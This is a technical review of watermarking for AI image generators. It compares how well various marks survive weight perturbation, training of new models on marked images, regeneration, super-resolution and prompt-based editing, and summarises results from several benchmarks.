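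Ordinary fine-tuning does not target the watermark, so the researchers also shifted the weights in the direction that damaged verification most. SleeperMark withstood random changes to its weights up to a size of about 0.009, but a directed change of 0.0003, thirty times smaller, caused a marked drop in verification. An owner who tests only random noise or fine-tuning can easily overestimate how robust the watermark is.

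Like the wide-flat-minimum method, Cert-LAS adds noise to the weights during training, with more noise in the layers that fine-tuning changes most. To check a suspect model, the verifier makes many noisy copies of it, counts how often the private classifier assigns the wrong class to their pictures, and compares this with the count for an unmarked reference model. If the count is high enough, a theorem guarantees that no change to the weights within a calculated distance can bring it below the threshold. Under the group's strongest directed attack, Cert-LAS's true-positive rate stayed above 96%, while the other marks failed completely, as did Cert-LAS without noise during verification.

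The guarantee does not cover larger changes. The test also requires a copy of the suspect model's weights, so someone who has only the model's images cannot run it. It suits disputes in which a court or another trusted party can demand the weights.

### Training another model on marked pictures

Someone who trains a new generator on watermarked images does not have the owner's decoder, trigger or starting noise, so the new model's outputs can carry the watermark only if the model learns it from those images.

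GANs can learn a watermark from their training images, as Yu and colleagues showed in 2021. Fei and colleagues retested Yu's method as one of two comparisons. The extractor read 85% of the bits from StyleGAN2's pictures and 94% to 98% from those of the three other GANs. But training failed to embed the message in the denoising and super-resolution models, where accuracy was 57% and 51% respectively. Restoration models should have done better under the squared-loss argument, since they train directly on pixel differences. Fei and colleagues say only that the method could not converge. The networks may have been unable to reproduce the hidden pattern because it varies with the picture.

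Watermarks carried over much less well between latent diffusion models in *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models*. The experiments fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on marked pictures from a first model and tested its new pictures for the mark. Three watermarks were detectable in every picture from the first model: Stable Signature, Tree-Ring and PRC, which hides a pseudorandom code in the starting noise. In the second model's pictures, the true-positive rate for each was 1% at a false-positive rate of 1%, the same as chance. Even fine-tuning for 800 passes over a single marked picture did not transfer any of them.

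The paper attributes the loss of a pixel watermark called Recipe to the autoencoder, which smoothed away the pattern as it compressed the pictures, so the pattern never reached the diffusion network. The other three marks were still readable after encoding, and the paper concludes that they disappeared because training in the latent space adds noise and removes it again. This conclusion is less secure for Stable Signature. Fernandez and colleagues had found that passing their pictures through the unmarked version of the same autoencoder erased the mark, so the autoencoder alone would be enough to explain its loss.

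Diffusion models that work directly on pixels did inherit watermarks. When the Recipe watermark passed from one such model to another, its true-positive rate fell only from 82.5% to 82.2%. Tree-Ring passed from Stable Diffusion to a pixel-space model with a true-positive rate of 80%, although the images were only 32 by 32 pixels. These models do not use an autoencoder, but at such low resolution they have little practical use.

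Noise in the latent space cannot be the whole explanation, because Rebuffi and colleagues watermarked a latent diffusion model by training it on marked encodings. After 100,000 steps, the extractor recovered an average of 94.8% of the bits from the model's new pictures across a range of edits, compared with 95.2% when a separate embedder marked each picture. Their embedder worked in the latent space, where the network learns, and used the same message every time. The training was also designed to transfer the mark. A pattern made for pixels may leave only a weak or irregular trace in the encodings, which a network is much less likely to learn.

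Their experiments with decoders support this. They trained a decoder to produce marked pictures from unmarked encodings, using only a loss that compared its pictures with the marked ones. The extractor recovered 94% of the bits when the mark came from the latent-space embedder, but only 51%, barely above chance, when it came from an otherwise similar pixel embedder. The group suggests that the pixel embedder's pattern is too fine for the decoder to reproduce. The result also depends on which decoder is trained. The same decoder learned the pixel watermark TrustMark with an average accuracy of 82%, but the decoder of a different, autoregressive model did not learn it at all.

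### Radioactive marks in autoregressive models

The radioactivity experiments also tested WIAR, a new watermark for autoregressive models that favours "green" tokens. The mark was detectable in 90% to 97% of the first model's pictures. After a second model of the same design was fine-tuned on 40,000 of those pictures, the mark was detectable in 29% to 38% of the second model's pictures, at a false-positive rate of 1%. That is too low to identify single pictures reliably, but an owner who can pool results from many pictures could still detect the mark.

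WIAR transferred only between models of the same design. The rate was 1% from one autoregressive family to another, or to Stable Diffusion. Two models with the same tokeniser encode a picture with the same codebook, so the second model can learn the preference for green tokens in its training pictures. A different tokeniser encodes the same picture as different tokens, so the preference is lost.

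*BitMark for Infinity* (Kerner, Meintz and colleagues, 2025), which involved some of the same researchers, reports a much stronger result. Infinity is an autoregressive model that predicts the individual bits of each token. BitMark divides short sequences of bits into green and red ones and makes the model more likely to produce the green ones. When the researchers converted Infinity's images back into tokens, they recovered only about 2% of the original tokens but 77% of the bits, so a mark in the bits is far more likely to survive.

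Two models, another copy of Infinity and Stable Diffusion 2.1, were fine-tuned on 1,000 marked pictures. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector found the mark in 99.7% of the pictures from the Infinity copy and 98.9% of those from Stable Diffusion. The Stable Diffusion result is surprising because that model has a different design and its own autoencoder. It contradicts any general rule that latent diffusion models cannot inherit a watermark.

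Kerner and colleagues attribute this to the mark changing both coarse and fine features. Other tests in the two papers fit this explanation. BitMark stayed detectable in every picture after a pass through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, and in 92% after a regeneration attack that adds and removes noise in latent space. The earlier work attributed the loss of other marks to these two steps. WIAR stayed detectable in 54% to 88% of pictures after the autoencoder, depending on the model, but in only 4% to 18% after a similar regeneration attack.

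BitMark's detector also has far more to count than WIAR's. WIAR's counts 680 tokens in a typical picture of 256 by 256 pixels, while BitMark's scores imply about 330,000 bit sequences in one of Infinity's larger pictures. Half of these sequences should be green in an unmarked picture, and an average of 57.6% were green in marked ones. In one of BitMark's robustness tests, the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate corresponded to a green share of about 50.6%. A second model can therefore count as marked after inheriting less than a tenth of the original bias.

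This sensitivity helps the owner, but it makes the choice of unmarked pictures for comparison critical. Fine-tuning on Infinity's pictures also changes a model's colours, textures and composition, and any of these changes could shift the green share by half a percentage point even if the pictures had no watermark. The most informative comparison would be with a Stable Diffusion model fine-tuned on unmarked Infinity pictures. If that model's green share stayed at 50%, the high detection rate would be strong evidence that the model trained on marked pictures had inherited the watermark.

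### Marking a dataset on purpose

Artists and photographers may want to add a radioactive watermark to pictures that are not AI-generated, so that they can tell whether someone has trained a model on them. *HMARK* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a watermark designed for this purpose. The embedder passes a picture through the last step of a diffusion model and changes the values at the network's narrowest point, which represent general features more than individual pixels. The visible effect is slight, such as a face that looks a little older or has different make-up.

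For a given message, the change at this point is the same in every picture. The pixels change differently each time, but the average picture across a dataset shifts in a consistent direction. A diffusion model learns the distribution of its training pictures, so it should learn this shift too. This reasoning resembles the squared-loss argument for copying. It does not prove that an extractor can read the message in the model's outputs, because the averages of two datasets can differ even when you can't tell from a single picture which dataset it came from.

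To test it, the group marked 10,000 pictures with an 8-bit message and used LoRA to fine-tune a model that generates faces. They report that the detector classified 98.57% of pictures correctly and found the mark in every picture from the fine-tuned model. They also report that the extractor read 95.07% of the bits. These results cover pictures with various distortions.

The main experiments fine-tune a model that works directly on pixels, without the autoencoder that removed Recipe's mark in Stable Diffusion. They therefore do not show that HMARK would pass to a latent diffusion model. The 8-bit message is another limitation, because about 1 in 256 unmarked pictures would match it by chance.

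The detector decides whether a mark is present without relying on the message, but its errors matter too. It found every marked picture with an overall accuracy of 98.57%, which implies a false-positive rate of nearly 3% if the test contained equal numbers of marked and unmarked pictures. The false-positive rate that matters to a photographer is for a model fine-tuned on similar pictures without the mark. Li and colleagues included such a control, using the unmarked originals.

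## Benchmarks of regeneration and super-resolution applied to watermarked images

A model owner who suspects copying or reuse can pool results from many outputs, but a platform checking an upload has only one image, which someone may have regenerated or enlarged after it was watermarked. Benchmarks measure how often a watermark is still detectable in such an image and how much the image has changed.

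### How the benchmarks work

Researchers mark a set of pictures with each watermark, transform the marked pictures at several strengths and run the extractor on the results. They report the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate, so that a lenient threshold cannot make a watermark look robust. They also measure image quality, because a transformation can destroy a watermark by ruining the picture.

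*WAVES* (An, Ding and colleagues, 2024) was the first large benchmark of this kind. It tested one watermark from each of three families: StegaStamp in the pixels, Stable Signature in the decoder weights and Tree-Ring in the starting noise. The researchers applied 26 transformations to pictures from three collections and set the false-positive rate at 0.1%. They combined eight quality measures into one degradation score, in which 0.1 marks the mildest tenth of the transformed pictures and 0.9 the worst tenth. The score therefore ranks damage relative to the other transformations and does not measure how visible it is. JPEG compression averaged just under 0.3 and blurring about 1.2.

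W-Bench, by Lu and colleagues, later added image editing. Abud, Yakushev and colleagues (2026) ran the largest benchmark so far, *WARP*, which tested 32 watermarks against 34 transformations on 1,000 pictures from each of two collections. They set the detection threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.01%. Setting it from real pictures would take far more than 10,000 unmarked ones, so they calculated it by treating extracted bits as fair coin flips. They checked this assumption for TrustMark on 100,000 unmarked photographs. The bits were not perfectly random, but the resulting true-positive rate differed only slightly from the calculated one. This supports the assumption for TrustMark but is little evidence that it holds for the other extractors.

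Detection at a false-positive rate of 0.01% requires 87% of the bits to be correct for a 30-bit message but only about 62% for a 256-bit message, so the comparison favours watermarks with long messages.

### Regeneration in WAVES

The table gives the average TPR in *WAVES* across all strengths tested. The last column gives the degradation score, which varied slightly between the three watermarks.

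| Transformation | StegaStamp | Tree-Ring | Stable Signature | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-compression autoencoder | 100% | 83% | 52% | 0.34–0.35 |
| Latent-diffusion autoencoder | 100% | 99% | 22% | 0.21–0.24 |
| One diffusion pass | 94% | 61% | 0.1% | 0.30–0.33 |
| Two diffusion passes | 94% | 51% | 0.1% | 0.33–0.37 |
| Four diffusion passes | 91% | 44% | 0% | 0.44–0.48 |

Detection of the Stable Signature watermark fell to chance after a single diffusion pass, which damaged the pictures only slightly more than JPEG compression did. The watermark comes from a specially trained decoder, and regeneration rebuilds the picture with a different one. StegaStamp was barely affected, probably because its developers trained it on harsh distortions that imitate printing and photographing. This robustness comes with a stronger pattern that can leave visible artefacts.

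Tree-Ring was in between. After a latent-diffusion autoencoder encoded and decoded the pictures, 99% of Tree-Ring marks were still detectable, so the large loss after diffusion must come mainly from adding noise and rebuilding the picture. The extractor's estimate of the starting noise is inexact even for an untouched picture. Zhao and colleagues had found Tree-Ring in nearly every regenerated image, but in *WAVES* its TPR was below 95% at every noise level tested.

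A single pass must use little enough noise for the model to restore the picture, but each further pass adds fresh noise to the previous result, and the small changes accumulate. For Tree-Ring, a second pass lowered the average TPR by another 10 percentage points and raised the degradation score by only 0.03. Two more passes lowered the TPR by a further 7 points and raised the score by 0.11.

However, repeated passes degraded the images more than a single pass did for the same drop in detection. At the strength where Tree-Ring's TPR fell to 70%, the degradation score was 0.31 for one pass, 0.33 for two and 0.36 for four. A benchmark that tests only single passes will overestimate how many watermarks survive on images that people have run through generators several times, but it does not overestimate the damage needed to remove a given share of them.

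### Regeneration with newer models

Abud and colleagues repeated the test with FLUX, a newer image generator. Regenerating images with FLUX, once or several times, was among the most destructive transformations in their benchmark and pushed the TPR of most pixel watermarks towards zero. Two starting-noise watermarks, Gaussian Shading and MaXsive, did much better. MaXsive adds an X-shaped pattern for correcting rotation and similar changes. Among pixel watermarks, the most robust across all transformations were StegaStamp and Robust-Wide, whose developers trained it to survive editing by text instruction.

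Measures that compare a regenerated picture with its source showed large changes. But on measures that rate a picture by itself, FLUX's versions scored at or near the top, sometimes above the watermarked originals. Regeneration therefore works for someone who needs a good picture of the same scene but not an exact copy of the photograph.

Larger pictures gave watermarks little protection against regeneration. The group compared 24 methods of pixel watermarking on five image collections, with pictures ranging from 299 by 299 to 2040 by 1300 pixels. Average bit accuracy after regeneration was 63% on the smallest pictures and 69% on the largest. Noise and compression lose much of their effect on large pictures because most extractors shrink a picture before reading it, which averages out small errors. Regeneration redraws the content itself, so shrinking averages out less of the damage.

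DiffPure, which also adds noise and then removes it, was relatively weak at erasing watermarks in the same benchmark, so these results do not apply to every diffusion method. The amount of noise and the model used for rebuilding may matter more than the general technique. Methods designed specifically to remove watermarks generally did so while changing the picture less than regeneration did.

Confining a watermark to one object in a picture does not protect it if someone regenerates that object. In *What Breaks Local Watermarks?*, Yao, Poór and colleagues (2026) tested five such watermarks by regenerating the marked object, and nearly all the extractors then did no better than guessing.

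### Regeneration of autoregressive images

Watermarks for autoregressive models also influence what the model draws, but their robustness to regeneration varies widely. In *On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation*, Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2026) tested IndexMark, ClusterMark and WMAR (Jovanović and colleagues), which favour certain tokens, and BitMark, which favours certain bits within each token. Each test used 1,000 watermarked images per model and a false-positive rate of 1%.

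After one diffusion regeneration, the detector still found IndexMark in 52% of pictures. WMAR's median p-value was 0.057, so more than half of its pictures failed the 1% threshold. ClusterMark did better, with a median p-value of about one in 100,000. It gives each group of similar tokens one colour, so when a small change to the picture alters a token, the new token often has the same colour.

Repeated passes removed most of the remaining watermarks, lowering the TPR to 3% for IndexMark, 2% for WMAR and 26% for ClusterMark. They also degraded the images, whose peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measured against the marked originals, fell from about 24 decibels after one pass to between 20 and 21 after several.

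BitMark was detectable in every picture after both tests, compared with 92% of pictures in Kerner and colleagues' own regeneration test. The median p-value was around 10⁻⁷⁰ even after repeated passes, so a much stricter threshold would hardly have changed the result. The detector is this sensitive because it counts so many bit sequences.

The comparison somewhat favours BitMark because its pictures were 1024 pixels across, while the others were 256 to 512. Regeneration also changed BitMark's pictures less, leaving a PSNR of 28 decibels after one pass. That may explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it. BitMark's sensitivity also has a drawback. Müller and colleagues could make ordinary photographs pass its detector, so a detection does not prove that the marked model made a picture.

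### A signature that must survive exactly

*MetaSeal* (Zhou, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses digital signatures to make watermarks harder to forge, although a signature must be recovered exactly, while most watermark detectors tolerate many errors in the message. A captioning model describes the picture, the owner signs the description with a private key, and an embedding network hides both in the picture as a QR code. To verify the picture, the same network is run backwards to recover the code, and anyone with the owner's public key can check the signature. Copying the code to an unrelated picture doesn't work well as a forgery, because the signed description doesn't match the new picture.

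If each of the signature's 512 bits had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, all of them would be correct only about 0.6% of the time. The QR code's built-in error correction makes the scheme practical. Verification succeeded on every unaltered image in the main tests and tolerated mild blur, noise and compression.

In the group's regeneration example, the recovered QR code no longer scanned and verification failed. The picture's PSNR against the unmarked original fell from 35.6 to 23.2 decibels, which means the typical pixel error rose from about 4 grey levels to about 18. Zhou and colleagues argue that this loss makes the altered picture less valuable. But the structural similarity fell only from 0.965 to 0.909, and the FLUX results show that a regenerated picture can differ considerably from its source and still look good.

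This single example does not establish a failure rate or show that regeneration erased every trace of the QR code. A detector that measured statistical similarity to the expected code might still have found a trace, but it would have lacked the cryptographic guarantee that was the reason for using a signature. Zhou and colleagues accept this fragility because they consider a forged attribution more harmful than a missing one.

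### Plain resizing and learned super-resolution

Plain resizing calculates each new pixel from its neighbours. Enlarging a picture this way adds no detail and discards little, so a watermark should survive well. MetaSeal's signatures passed verification in every picture enlarged by a factor of 1.5 or 2. Shrinking damages a watermark more because it merges neighbouring pixels and loses fine patterns. It lowered MetaSeal's verification rate.

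A starting-noise watermark can survive substantial shrinking. In *OSI* (2026), Gaussian Shading had a bit accuracy of 99.8% on untouched pictures and 94.6% on pictures shrunk to 25% and then restored to their original size. These figures are for the setting with the most copies of each bit, which makes the message easier to recover from a damaged picture.

Learned super-resolution also adds detail that the small picture lacks, generating plausible hair, leaves or brickwork based on the model's training images. There is no reason to expect this added detail to contain the watermark. Some of these models also remove noise and compression damage, and they may remove a faint watermark too.

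The effect of super-resolution on a watermark should depend on whether someone shrinks the image first. A model that enlarges a marked image directly receives the whole watermark and may preserve its coarser parts. Shrinking the image first removes the watermark's fine parts, and the model then fills in new detail. *PTW* (2023) describes shrinking and then enlarging as the first use of super-resolution models against watermarks in image generators.

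Few studies have measured how well watermarks survive learned super-resolution. Abud and colleagues tested Real-ESRGAN, a model that restores and enlarges damaged pictures, and found that it removed some watermark information but was less effective than dedicated removal methods. They grouped it with several other restoration and cleaning models. Across the group, bit accuracy averaged 83% on the smallest pictures and 91% on the largest, compared with 63% and 69% for regeneration. These averages are only a rough guide to Real-ESRGAN because the models in the group differed considerably in strength.

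These figures suggest that a long message in a pixel watermark would often survive such an enlarger, while a short one might not. They are weaker evidence about diffusion-based enlargers, which start from random noise and can invent more detail. A pixel watermark would probably fare worse there, and a mark that shaped the composition might fare better, but both expectations need testing. Stable Signature's 98% bit accuracy in super-resolution does not show whether an existing watermark survives enlargement, because the enlarger's own decoder writes the watermark into the finished picture.

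### Using super-resolution to embed a watermark

A super-resolution model can also add a watermark to an existing photograph. In *SuperMark* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the owner shrinks a 512 by 512 picture to 128 by 128, then has a diffusion model enlarge it to its original size. The model normally starts from random noise, but here it starts from noise that carries a 32-bit message, written with Gaussian Shading. The small picture determines the scene, and the marked noise influences the details that the model adds.

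The enlarged picture E has lost some of the original's true detail, so the owner does not publish it as it is. She moves the original picture I only part of the way towards it:

marked picture = I + s(E − I).

The embedding strength s is 0.4 by default. At 0 the picture would be unchanged, and at 1 it would be the enlarged version.

To read the message, the extractor encodes the marked picture and makes a small copy of it. It then runs the super-resolution model backwards, guided by the small copy, to estimate the starting noise, and reads the message from that noise. Neither stage requires training, but both are slow because the model takes many steps in each direction.

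Hu and colleagues compared SuperMark with nine pixel-level methods on 500 photographs. The table gives seven of the ten results, ordered by how much the watermark typically changes a pixel, calculated from the reported PSNR. The autoencoder column averages two compression models.

| Watermark | Typical change, grey levels | Bit accuracy after autoencoders | Bit accuracy after diffusion regeneration |
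|---|---|---|---|
| MBRS | 1.8 | 56% | 53% |
| RivaGAN | 2.4 | 56% | 64% |
| PIMoG | 3.4 | 62% | 55% |
| SepMark | 4.1 | 84% | 75% |
| SuperMark | 6.0 | 93% | 87% |
| StegaStamp | 9.4 | 99.8% | 93% |
| RoSteALS | 9.8 | 91% | 85% |

The three omitted methods changed pixels by 2 to 3 grey levels, and their accuracy was close to 50% after every regeneration. SuperMark was more accurate than RoSteALS and changed the picture less, but StegaStamp was the most robust.

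An average bit accuracy of 87% is good but leaves little margin at a strict threshold. If bits fail independently, about 78% of SuperMark's regenerated images would still be detected at a false-positive rate of one in ten thousand.

The group also tried a Tree-Ring pattern in place of the message and detected it in 95% of regenerated pictures. That figure is hard to interpret because they counted any p-value below 0.9 as a detection. If the p-values are accurate, this threshold would also flag nine out of ten unmarked pictures as watermarked.

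SuperMark's tests cover regeneration, compression, cropping and other changes, but not a second super-resolution model applied to the marked picture. Hu and colleagues warn that shrinking an enlarged picture to a quarter of its width discards much of the mark. They avoid this during embedding by shrinking the original first. Later shrinking the published picture and enlarging it with another model could cause the same loss.

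### How well the theorem fits

According to the theorem on regeneration, the size of the watermark relative to the added noise limits detection. Fainter pixel watermarks should therefore be easier to remove, and the SuperMark comparison fits this prediction well. After diffusion, all six methods that changed pixels by less than 3.5 grey levels had a bit accuracy of 64% or lower, while the four that changed them more kept about 75% or higher. StegaStamp's survival in *WAVES* also fits the prediction.

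However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of watermark size, because the methods also differ in message length and in the distortions they were trained to resist. For instance, StegaStamp's training on harsh distortions produced both a strong pattern and an extractor that tolerates damage.

None of these benchmarks measured how far apart an encoder places the marked and unmarked versions of a picture, so they cannot test the formula. But we can use the formula to calculate the smallest separation that would allow an observed result. StegaStamp's TPR of 94% at a false-positive rate of 0.1% after one diffusion pass requires the encodings to be at least 4.7 noise standard deviations apart, assuming that the false-positive rate also holds for regenerated unmarked pictures. A low TPR does not show that the encodings are close together, since the mark may still be there in a form that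 the extractor cannot read.

Some losses also have little to do with the noise in the theorem. Stable Signature fell to 22% after images passed through a latent-diffusion autoencoder with no diffusion step. The encoder evidently discarded much of the pattern, and nothing in the new decoder would restore it.

Under the theorem, watermarks that affect the composition can survive but are not guaranteed to, and the results vary. Gaussian Shading and MaXsive survived regeneration with FLUX, but Tree-Ring lost about four in ten detections after one diffusion pass in *WAVES*, and IndexMark nearly disappeared after several passes. Even if an IndexMark picture keeps the same scene, small changes can alter the tokens its detector needs.

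Most of the evidence that starting-noise watermarks have an advantage also comes from tests in which the methods marked different images. In *WARP*, each noise-based method marks images from its own generator, while the pixel-level methods mark existing images. SuperMark is an exception because it puts a noise-based mark into the same photographs as the pixel-level methods it is compared with. It beat eight of those nine methods after diffusion regeneration, but seven of the nine changed the photographs less than it did.

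## Benchmarks of prompt editing, style transfer and inpainting

Unlike regeneration, which aims to reproduce the same picture, editing deliberately changes it, for example by replacing a dog with a cat or removing a car from a street. A watermark survives only if the edit preserves the part of the picture that holds it.

Lee and Cho's October 2026 benchmark measures the damage editing does to watermarks separately from the damage done by later processing. All the watermarks in it rely on a diffusion model's starting noise, but differences in their designs affect the results.

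### Two ways to write in the starting noise

Stable Diffusion 2.1 starts a 512 by 512 picture from 16,384 random numbers, arranged in four channels of 64 by 64. Tree-Ring changes only one channel. It takes the channel's Fourier transform, which describes the channel as a sum of waves, and replaces the 613 coefficients for the coarsest waves with a secret pattern of rings. It then reverses the transform, and the model generates the picture as usual. To detect the watermark, Tree-Ring estimates the starting noise from the finished picture, transforms the same channel and checks whether those 613 coefficients are close enough to the secret pattern.

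Gaussian Shading uses all 16,384 numbers in the noise. The embedder makes 64 copies of each bit of a 256-bit message and encrypts them so that they look random. Each encrypted bit sets the sign of one number. Because the signs look random, the noise has the same distribution as ordinary noise. The extractor estimates the noise, decrypts the signs and takes a majority vote among the 64 copies of each bit.

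The vote makes Gaussian Shading very sensitive. If 60% of the signs are right and errors are independent, about 95% of the message bits are recovered correctly. The benchmark's detection rule requires only 147 matching bits out of 256, and about half of marked pictures would meet that threshold with 51.2% of the signs right.

### Eight watermarks and five editors

Lee and Cho tested six other methods. Two are their own earlier designs, HSTR and HSQR, which put a ring pattern and a QR code into the central part of the starting noise. ZoDiac watermarks an existing picture by estimating its starting noise, adjusting that noise to contain a ring pattern and regenerating the picture. PRC, T2SMark and TAG-WM spread a code or message across the noise.

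The five editors change a picture to fit a new text prompt. Two are versions of Prompt-to-Prompt, which estimates the picture's starting noise and generates from it again with the new prompt. It preserves the layout by reusing the model's record of which words influenced which parts of the picture. InfEdit controls the layout similarly but does not estimate the noise. FlowEdit, which Lee and Cho ran with Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, moves the picture along the difference between the model's predictions for the old and new prompts.

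For each watermark, the benchmark used pictures generated from 100 captions and edited each one in five ways. The edits changed an object, the background, an attribute or colour, a pose or shape, or the style, for example by adding "A sketch of" to the prompt. Each editor ran at four strengths, giving 160 combinations of watermark, editor and strength, and about 80,000 edited pictures.

The extractor checked each edited picture undistorted and after each of seven distortions, including compression, blur and brightness changes. The table gives the range of average TPRs across the five editors at their main settings, for a nominal false-positive rate of 1%. The last column shows the effect of the same distortions on unedited pictures.

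| Watermark | Editing only | Editing, then one distortion | One distortion, no editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 63–80% | 36–47% | 66% |
| ZoDiac | 98.6–100% | 82–91% | 94% |
| PRC | 99.4–100% | 80–93% | 94% |
| HSTR | 100% | 93–97% | 97% |
| HSQR | 100% | 99.1–99.7% | 99.7% |
| TAG-WM | 100% | 99.7–99.9% | 99.7% |
| T2SMark | 100% | 99.8–99.9% | 99.9% |
| Gaussian Shading | 100% | 99.8–99.9% | 99.9% |

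After editing alone, only Tree-Ring's detection rate stood apart from the others. The later distortions widened the differences, partly because they reduced detection even in unedited pictures. Without any editing, they lowered detection of ZoDiac and PRC to 94%, and editing lowered it by a further 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the editor. The brightness change was particularly harsh. It multiplied brightness by a random factor of up to seven, which alone cut detection of unedited ZoDiac pictures to 69%.

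Stronger edits made the watermarks harder to detect. At FlowEdit's strongest setting with Stable Diffusion 3, the average true positive rate over the edited pictures and their distorted copies was 17% for Tree-Ring, 59% for ZoDiac and 74% for HSTR, but still 99.6% for Gaussian Shading.

Style transfer was the worst of the five edits in 77 of the 160 combinations, compared with 31 for object swaps. These counts don't measure how much worse it was. At the main settings, a watermark's TPR for its worst kind of edit was at most 7 points below its average. When Lee and Cho repeated the InfEdit tests with five sets of random seeds, results for any one watermark differed by at most about 2 points between kinds of edit, and style transfer was not consistently the worst.

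Lee and Cho also looked for reasons why some watermarks survive better. They measured how much the edits overlapped the pixels that most affect the extractor's score, since a watermark might last longer if edits miss those pixels, but this barely improved their predictions. The score separation d' before editing was a better guide. Tree-Ring had the lowest d' at 4.05, ZoDiac, PRC and HSTR had between 8 and 11, and the most robust methods with a measured d' had more than 20. Tests that varied the embedding strength within two methods support this pattern, but the comparison covers only a handful of methods, which also differ in other respects. When Lee and Cho left Tree-Ring out and predicted its TPR from the other methods, the error averaged 26 points.

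### A chain of five edits

A picture online may pass through several editors. Lee and Cho simulated this by using InfEdit to swap an object, then change the style, the background, an attribute or colour, and finally the pose or shape. Each edit started from the previous result. The table covers pictures with no further distortion.

| Watermark | d' before editing | d' after one edit | d' after five edits | TPR after five edits |
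|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 4.05 | 2.83 | 0.92 | 6% |
| ZoDiac | 8.03 | 5.31 | 2.44 | 77% |
| PRC | 9.62 | 5.54 | 3.09 | 100% |
| HSTR | 10.69 | 6.48 | 3.92 | 98% |
| HSQR | 20.67 | 11.65 | 7.82 | 100% |
| TAG-WM | 22.60 | 22.37 | 16.60 | 100% |
| T2SMark | 23.35 | 14.29 | 9.41 | 100% |
| Gaussian Shading | not measured | not measured | not measured | 100% |

Tree-Ring's TPR fell from 98% to 77% after the first edit, 40% after the second and 21% after the third. PRC's TPR stayed at 100% through all five edits, although its d' fell by two-thirds. When Lee and Cho also changed the brightness, this lost margin reduced detection, and PRC's TPR fell from 83% before the edits to 52% after all five.

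The d' values are only a rough guide to detection. If scores followed bell curves of equal spread, a d' of 3.1 would give a TPR of about 78%, but PRC's was 100%. The chain also covers only one editor and about 100 pictures per watermark, so it does not show how many edits the strongest methods could withstand.

All eight methods depend on starting noise, either the noise used at generation or an estimate of it for an existing picture. These results therefore do not extend to watermarks that an embedder adds to finished pixels.

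### Pixel watermarks under whole-picture editing

W-Bench, by Lu and colleagues, covers pixel watermarks. It includes three editors that follow written instructions and may change the whole picture: Instruct-Pix2Pix, MagicBrush and UltraEdit. These editors often make small changes to the background even when an instruction concerns one object. The table shows the TPR at a false-positive rate of 0.1% for five of the eleven existing watermarks and for two versions of VINE, the group's own method. The typical change each watermark makes to a pixel is calculated from its reported PSNR.

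| Watermark | Typical change, grey levels | Instruct-Pix2Pix | MagicBrush | UltraEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RivaGAN | 2.4 | 6% | 34% | 4% |
| TrustMark | 2.2 | 78% | 86% | 43% |
| MBRS | 10.9 | 84% | 89% | 8% |
| SepMark | 4.3 | 88% | 83% | 52% |
| StegaStamp | 8.4 | 94% | 91% | 51% |
| VINE-Base | 2.4 | 96% | 89% | 81% |
| VINE-Robust | 3.5 | 97% | 95% | 87% |

Lu and colleagues based VINE on a test of what image-editing models remove. They added ring patterns to pictures at coarse, medium and fine scales, edited the pictures, and compared the results with edits of the unmarked originals. The models mostly erased the medium and fine patterns and left the coarse ones. Some kinds of blur had a similar effect.

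Training an embedder through a diffusion editor takes a lot of memory, so the group trained with blur instead. With a simple embedder, adding blur raised detection after Instruct-Pix2Pix from 64% to 81% and after UltraEdit from 33% to 62%, but made the watermark more visible. They recovered the lost image quality by building the embedder from SDXL-Turbo, a pretrained single-step image generator. VINE-Base was trained without any editor. VINE-Robust was trained further on Instruct-Pix2Pix edits, so its results with the other two editors are the better test of whether the method generalises.

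The same watermarking method can be applied at different strengths in different tests. MBRS changed pixels about six times as much in W-Bench as in the SuperMark comparison. Regeneration left it almost unreadable in the SuperMark comparison, but in W-Bench it was still detected in over 99% of regenerated pictures. The stronger MBRS mark did not hold up against UltraEdit, though, and VINE-Base did far better on that test with a much fainter mark.

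### The same watermark under different editors

VINE's high detection rates did not hold with a newer editor. *Are Watermarked Images Editable?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested VINE, TrustMark and SleeperMark, which adds a 48-bit message to pictures as its own model generates them. The main editor was FLUX.1 Kontext, which follows free-form instructions. The other two, DiffusionCLIP and Eff-Diff, need separate training for each kind of change. The table gives the true-positive rate (TPR) at a nominal false-positive rate of 1%.

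| Watermark and pictures | FLUX.1 Kontext | Eff-Diff | DiffusionCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| VINE, bedrooms | 24% | 83% | 99.8% |
| VINE, churches | 42% | 98% | 100% |
| TrustMark, bedrooms | 16% | 85% | 95% |
| TrustMark, churches | 42% | 99% | 96% |
| SleeperMark, bedrooms | 18% | 44% | 99.6% |
| SleeperMark, churches | 34% | 99% | 99.9% |

Every Kontext figure comes from only 30 test pictures, each edited twice, but the gaps between editors are far too large to be due to chance. The instructions for bedrooms and churches were drastic, such as turning a church into a modern skyscraper. On everyday scenes, where some instructions only changed the lighting or added a butterfly, Kontext left 61% to 75% of the watermarks detectable.

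Wu and colleagues retrained the VINE and TrustMark extractors on edited pictures. For pictures of bedrooms, detection stayed between 15% and 23%, even when they increased TrustMark's training set from 400 edits to 3,200. The extractors memorised the training edits and did little better than guessing on new ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that the edits had erased the watermark so thoroughly that no extractor could recover it. That is plausible, but all the training edits came from the same 50 pictures, and an extractor trained on thousands of different pictures might find a trace that these missed.

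Their own solution, SafeMark, instead fine-tunes the editor, with one loss term that penalises differences from the original editor's output and another that penalises errors in the extracted message. Detection after Kontext edits rose to 98–100%, and most results looked almost the same as the original edits. The extractor flagged at most 1.1% of edited pictures that had no watermark beforehand, so the editor was not simply adding a watermark to every picture. When the input carried a random new message, the extractor recovered it with a bit accuracy of 0.92 to 0.99.

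SafeMark could suit an editing service that wants to preserve its customers' watermarks. The service would need access to each watermark's extractor during training, and the experiments used a separately trained version of the editor for each watermark. SafeMark does not protect watermarks when someone uses the original editor.

### Why the benchmarks disagree

Lee and Cho found near-perfect survival for seven of eight watermarks, W-Bench found mixed results, and Wu and colleagues found that most watermarks disappeared from heavily edited scenes. These findings can all be true because the studies used different watermarks, editors and thresholds.

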